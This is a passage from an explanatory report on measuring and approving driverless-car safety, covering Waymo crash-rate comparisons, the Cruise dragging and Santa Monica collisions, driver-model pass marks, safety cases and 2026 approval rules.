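| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

The last type accounts for about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Unexpected braking, a risk described earlier, could contribute to these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* checked the crash reports of all US operators for signs of this. The driverless vehicles were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. These figures give no sign that unexpected stops are to blame, but they don't rule out sharp braking by a moving car.

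Comparisons based on few crashes can also be wrong about which rate is higher. The IIHS study found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval for the ratio ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data show nine injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65, so a higher rate is very unlikely.

In the IIHS data, 26 of Waymo's 64 crashes (41 per cent) happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that the cars drive worse at night, or that taxis work more at night. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because neither Waymo nor the authorities publish miles by light or weather. If 40 per cent of Waymo's miles were in darkness, its crash rates by night and by day would be almost equal, at 1.3 per million miles. If only 20 per cent were, the night rate would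 be 2.6 and the day rate 0.95. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, too few to learn much from even if the mileage were known. Staged tests with controlled light and rain are still better evidence on these conditions.

### The critics' case

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Much of the data outsiders use comes from the company being assessed. Waymo supplies the mileage for both its own analysis and the IIHS study, and operators write the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read. The order lets companies ask to keep parts of those descriptions confidential, and nearly all the descriptions were partly redacted.

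Failing to report a crash can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, but no such penalty applies to the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. A small error in that mileage would not matter, because the IIHS ratio would reach 1 only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed. Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on Waymo's crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88 per cent lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). However, Waymo worked with the insurer on that research, and the claim rates still rely on Waymo's mileage.

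A stronger objection is that driverless cars can be empty, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of these, 81 per cent were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of the occupied cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars.

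Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is empty. The airbag crash rate has fallen as much as the injury rate, and the overall IIHS ratio of 0.32 includes crashes without injuries, so empty seats don't account for either result. But they do make the reduction in injuries look larger than it is. If the empty cars in the IIHS sample had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 19 to about 26 per cent of the human rate.

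Another complaint is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for measuring the effect on road safety today, because those people are on the road, but it is a low standard for judging how well a machine drives. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Applying that estimate to the IIHS figures lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 53 per cent lower. Waymo's insurance claims are also still 90 per cent lower for injuries and 86 per cent lower for property damage when the comparison includes only recent car models.

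There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with that rate would have about six on average in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate fatal crash rate, but its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

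An analyst also can't assume that deaths will fall as much as injuries. Fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or motorcyclist, or vehicles meeting head-on. Waymo has greatly reduced the first three types, but its cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, against 13 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The results of this scenario-based test depend on how well the simulation reproduces the original crashes.

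Crash rates leave out some harms, such as a driverless car blocking a fire engine without touching it. If a driverless car's sudden stop makes two other cars collide, NHTSA's order requires a report when someone alleges that the stop contributed. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its rates because police data don't list vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent but omits a kind of harm that badly timed stops could cause. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses.

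Driverless taxis could increase traffic. Waymo argues that they would have to increase total mileage by over 80 per cent before crashes rose overall, but its arithmetic is wrong. At 18 per cent of the human injury crash rate, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But when a passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no car journey, so any crash on it adds to the total.

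### What other operators publish

As of December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had released both crash data and detailed mileage for a driverless fleet. Teoh and colleagues found in July 2026 that other companies published very limited mileage figures or none.

The IIHS sample includes 53 crashes involving Zoox, which is developing a robotaxi. Ten were possibly reportable to police, and none of those ten counted as driverless operation. Without mileage data, nobody can calculate a crash rate for Zoox.

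Tesla has published figures for miles between crashes with its driver assistance system. The supervising driver can prevent crashes, so the figures do not measure how safely the car would drive alone. Federal crash reports for driver assistance and automated systems are not comparable, because companies must report crashes with towed vehicles or minor property damage for automated systems but not for driver assistance.

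Baidu runs driverless taxis in Chinese cities and has published ride totals, which cannot be used in place of miles to calculate a crash rate. The US order lists Apollo Autonomous Driving USA, a company named after Baidu's driving platform, but covers only crashes on American roads. An analyst would need local crash and mileage data to build a benchmark for Baidu's cars in China.

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that operators have without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all US operators and compared the results with a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the automated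 vehicle was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. However, a low share does not prove a low rate, because an operator's share of turning crashes could be low just because it had more crashes of every other kind.

The same study found two ways to misread the federal data. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, which General Motors owned, entered "remote". A researcher who keeps only the reports marked "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is also an unreliable sign of a severe crash, because companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even when the damage is slight. The automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle needed a tow.

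### The Cruise dragging case

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it while pulling over. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further. Cruise ended its driverless service that month, and NHTSA later settled with the company over its failure to report the crash fully.

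This event adds one to the count in a table of crashes per million miles, the same as a collision that dents a door. It would carry more weight in a table of serious injuries, but that table would still not separate the harm from the first impact from the harm that came afterwards. A count of only the crashes that the automated vehicle caused might leave the event out, because another driver started the sequence. The order's data also depended on Cruise's account of what happened.

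A human driver who felt a person under the car would be expected to stay put. The Cruise car moved out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor collision but was dangerous here because a person was under the car, and the car lacked that information. No crash rate would have revealed this fault beforehand, because the situation is so rare. A track test could have revealed it if the tester had thought to throw a dummy into the car's path from the next lane and had kept recording after the impact. Many tests, including the Mcity traffic laps, end the run at the first contact.

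## Setting the pass mark and using the result for approval

Once the runs are finished, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. Regulators and developers mainly choose between four kinds of pass mark:

| Pass mark | Main advantage | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in any avoidable case | Anyone can check it run by run | Near misses, and crashes that the tester wrongly classed as unavoidable |
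| At least as good as a modelled attentive driver | It sets a standard for each encounter, including the impact speed when a crash is unavoidable | Crashes that a machine could avoid but the model could not, and poor driving before the encounter began |
| Crash rate below the human average | It measures the effect on road safety | A serious weakness in a rare situation |
| Crash rate below the human average by a stated margin | It allows for errors in the human benchmark | The same rare weakness, if the overall rate is low enough |

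### Collision limits and crash rates

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers automated lane keeping. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it was the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a trip. The regulation bans foreseeable and preventable collisions, but testers can use this as a pass mark only if they can define "preventable".

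If every collision counted as preventable, cars would have to drive very slowly on some streets. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) gives the example of a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, where a child could run out at any point. To stop for a child who appears 3 metres ahead on a dry road, a car that reacts in half a second can drive at no more than 9 mph.

A rule against any collision also gets stricter as the tester adds runs, as it did at Mcity. A crash rate avoids both problems but requires a choice of unit. The EU's 2022 approval rules use accidents per hour to avoid the influence of speed, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). This unit favours slow vehicles. At the same crash rate per mile, a vehicle averaging 12 mph has half as many crashes per hour as one averaging 24 mph.

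Whichever unit the tester uses, the vehicle should pass only if the upper end of its interval is below the mark. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 0.65 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.96. Waymo would therefore pass if the mark were the human average but fail if it were half that. The stricter mark protects the public if the human benchmark is too high, a real risk because two analyses of one city can differ fivefold. But it would also keep off the road a vehicle that would probably have prevented about a third of the crashes.

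### The driver models in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 includes two reference driver models, which are sets of equations meant to represent a competent and careful driver. They give guidance on which crashes such a driver could prevent when the car ahead brakes, another car cuts in, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one.

In a cut-in, the first model works as follows, according to Olleja:

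1. The driver ignores small sideways movements. The other car has a "wandering zone" in the middle of its lane, which is as wide as the car plus 0.375 metres on each side.
2. The driver notices a cut-in when the other car leaves this zone and the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
3. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking increases steadily and reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

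In the cut-in used earlier, the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The modelled driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, by which time only half a metre is left. The driver therefore hits the other car at almost the full closing speed, and the crash counts as unpreventable. However, a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7.8 m/s² stops 0.6 metres short. A tester who used this model as the pass mark would therefore excuse a crash that a faster-reacting vehicle could avoid. If the closing speed is 6 m/s, the modelled driver stops about a metre short, so a vehicle that collides fails the test.

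The second model projects the paths of both cars and starts braking if the paths will overlap, even if the collision is still far off. It brakes gently at first and then harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s².

### Do the models behave like careful drivers?

Olleja and two colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model respond instead.

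The first model braked half a second later than the real drivers on average, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers, sometimes when the other car had barely moved sideways. Olleja concludes that the first model is not careful enough and the second is at times too careful to be competent. Using the first as a target could lead a developer to release a vehicle that brakes too late, while using the second could keep an adequate vehicle off the road.

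Using only near-crashes weakens the evidence against the first model, because the sample leaves out drivers who reacted too late and crashed. The remaining drivers therefore reacted faster than average, and almost any realistic model would seem slow by comparison. This selection cannot explain why the second model braked even earlier than those drivers did.

Olleja writes that the first model's values appear to come from a small sample of drivers in a Japanese driving simulator, and to have no direct link to how careful those drivers were.

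### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo has built a stricter model for its own tests, representing a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger when it begins. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The comparison has four steps:

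1. Measure how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A car that suddenly swerves gives clear evidence of danger sooner than one that drifts.
2. Calculate the response time, which rises in a straight line with the time from step 1. The researchers fitted this line to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road.
3. Simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best result. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing how the others would end.
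4. Run Waymo's software through the same scenario and compare the results.

Waymo can make the test harder by shortening the response time, and it sets a stricter standard for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. The paper does not give the values, so an outside laboratory could not reproduce the pass mark.

In 2022, Waymo used the method before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, on streets with limits of up to 30 mph. The test had more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, its software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. The threshold for a likely serious injury was a 10 per cent risk for most people outside a vehicle but 1.5 per cent for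 child pedestrians.

Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but do not publish the number of collisions. All of them worked for Waymo, which wrote the test, set the pass mark and judged the result.

Comparing results group by group prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but failures within a group can still be offset by successes. In a group of average size, about 370 scenarios, the software could hit five pedestrians whom the model avoids and still pass, provided it avoids five others whom the model hits.

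The method's collision count also excludes impacts to the rear of the Waymo car and any impact while the car is stationary. The method does not estimate the risk that sudden braking or swerving will cause a second crash with someone else. A vehicle that brakes too sharply could therefore pass.

Testers should examine how the vehicle behaved as well as count collisions. One new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous version. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, because the software still met the pass mark.

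Waymo then checked its list of scenarios against 419 collisions from simulations of what might have happened in road testing if the test driver had not taken over. The list did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added new scenarios, but its software had already passed the test without them.

### The collision in Santa Monica

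On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, in the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On these figures, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at contact that it would have had at 14 mph.

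Official sources confirm only part of this. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the girl reported minor injuries. It does not include the impact speed or the comparison with a human driver, both of which come only from Waymo.

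The comparison depends on a small difference in reaction time. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7.8 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point, the driver needs to start braking only 0.27 seconds later than the car to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. An error of that size in the model's reaction time could remove the car's whole advantage.

Waymo's comparison also starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would already have been going slower. A driver who began braking at the same point and equally hard, but from just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching her (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9, whatever the braking rate).

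The car had reason to slow down even though the speed limit was 25 mph. It was only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, and five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

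Both assessments could be right. The car may have reacted better than an attentive person would have once the girl appeared, but still have been going too fast for the place. To test whether a vehicle approaches too fast, the tester has to start the run well before the child appears and let the vehicle choose its own speed.

### A good average with one bad failure

Suppose a driverless taxi has 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.20 for human drivers on the same streets. In track tests, it repeatedly hits a dummy that moves out from behind a bus, although an attentive driver would stop in time. This weakness causes 0.01 of its 0.05 serious crashes per million miles.

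The case for approval is that fewer people would get hurt. Over 100 million miles, the taxis would have five serious crashes and human drivers would have 20. If a regulator keeps the taxis off the road while the developer fixes the fault, and human drivers cover that distance instead, there will be one fewer serious crash beside a bus and 16 more of other kinds.

The case against approval is that different people gain and lose from it. A pedestrian hit by a taxi beside a bus might have been safe with an attentive human driver, and the developer knew about the fault. Because all the taxis share the fault, the developer can expect the same crash again.

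The answer depends partly on how well the regulator knows the average. Before launch, nobody has 100 million miles of road data, so the rate of 0.05 is a prediction from simulation and limited testing. At that stage, the failure beside the bus should carry more weight, because the tester has seen it happen and it may be a sign of other faults that the prediction misses.

The decision also depends on whether the operator can avoid the danger in the meantime. If the taxis can keep away from streets with bus stops, or pass every stopped bus at 10 mph, the regulator can approve them on that condition and the tester can check that they comply. If no such restriction is possible and a long road record confirms the low crash rate, withdrawing the taxis would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

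### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with the evidence for each claim. It lets a regulator combine track tests, simulation, company audits and road data, none of which is enough alone. Here is part of an invented one:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids a child who steps out, by day, at up to 30 mph | Repeated track runs and simulated variations | Did the car choose its own speed before the child appeared? |
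| The simulation predicts how the car behaves | The same cases on a track and in simulation | Who chose the cases? |
| The car stays within its operational design domain | Tests with increasing rain and failing light | Where did it stop? |
| The company finds and corrects faults | An audit of its safety procedures | Which road incidents led to new test cases? |

The developer has to explain why the evidence is enough. Suppose it claims that its car has fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, and offers 299 clean track runs with a child dummy. Those runs support the claim but cannot prove it, because the upper bound on the crash probability is still 1 per cent. If the car meets such a child once in 10,000 miles, this scenario alone could cause as many as one crash per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for all pedestrian injury crashes is only about 0.34 per million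 miles. The developer would need about 870 clean runs to get the bound down to that level, and would still have to add the risk from the other pedestrian scenarios.

A safety case can also be misleading, because the developer writes it, chooses the evidence and knows the system better than the assessor does. An independent test with secret cases is a useful check because the developer has not selected the results.

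### Approval rules in late 2026

**United Nations.** The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 consist of two documents. One is a UN Regulation, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest this can happen is the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

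The UN Regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer runs virtual, track and road tests and writes a safety case. A national approval authority reviews the case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor may review it under the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities can also ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

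Neither document sets a fixed test for everyone. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass criteria, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. The manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no method would be presumed better than another. This allows for new technology and better driver models, but two authorities could reach different decisions about similar vehicles.

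The European Union (EU) has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes changes up to 24 March 2026. The rules cover vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking in predefined car parks. A manufacturer can apply for approval of a single vehicle or a whole type. The 2022 rules and Regulation 157 remain relevant during the objection period for the new UN Regulation.

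**United States.** Federal law does not require a driverless car to pass a government driving test before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. States can require their own permits, as California does. The United States helped write the global technical regulation, but NHTSA would have to turn it into American rules before it applied there. NHTSA also plans to make crash reporting permanent, which would extend monitoring but would not add a test before launch.

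Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, and leaves the detailed requirements to later rules. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads by providing a uniform approach to safety, approval and data recording.

In June 2026, China's industry ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards for level 3 and level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported the same day that the drafting was complete and the standard was awaiting approval. The standard includes standardised test scenarios, which would make vehicles easier to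 compare than the UN approach does but would also give developers a known set of cases to tune for.

### Monitoring after approval

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously and report on their performance. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores safety-relevant data for the authorities, according to UN News. In the United States, a crash report can lead to an investigation. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation that same day into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which was in an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

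The safety case should state in advance which road results would disprove it. Suppose a developer claims at most one serious crash per 10 million miles, and the regulator decides to suspend approval if the fleet has four or more in its first 10 million miles. If the claim is true, the fleet has at most a 2 per cent chance of being suspended. But a fleet with three times the claimed crash rate has a 65 per cent chance of staying below four crashes. Lowering the limit to three would raise the chance of suspending that fleet from 35 to 58 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of suspending a fleet exactly at the claimed rate from 2 to 8 per cent. A lower limit makes more sense if reaching it leads first to an investigation or a speed restriction, because a false alarm then does less harm than a suspension would.
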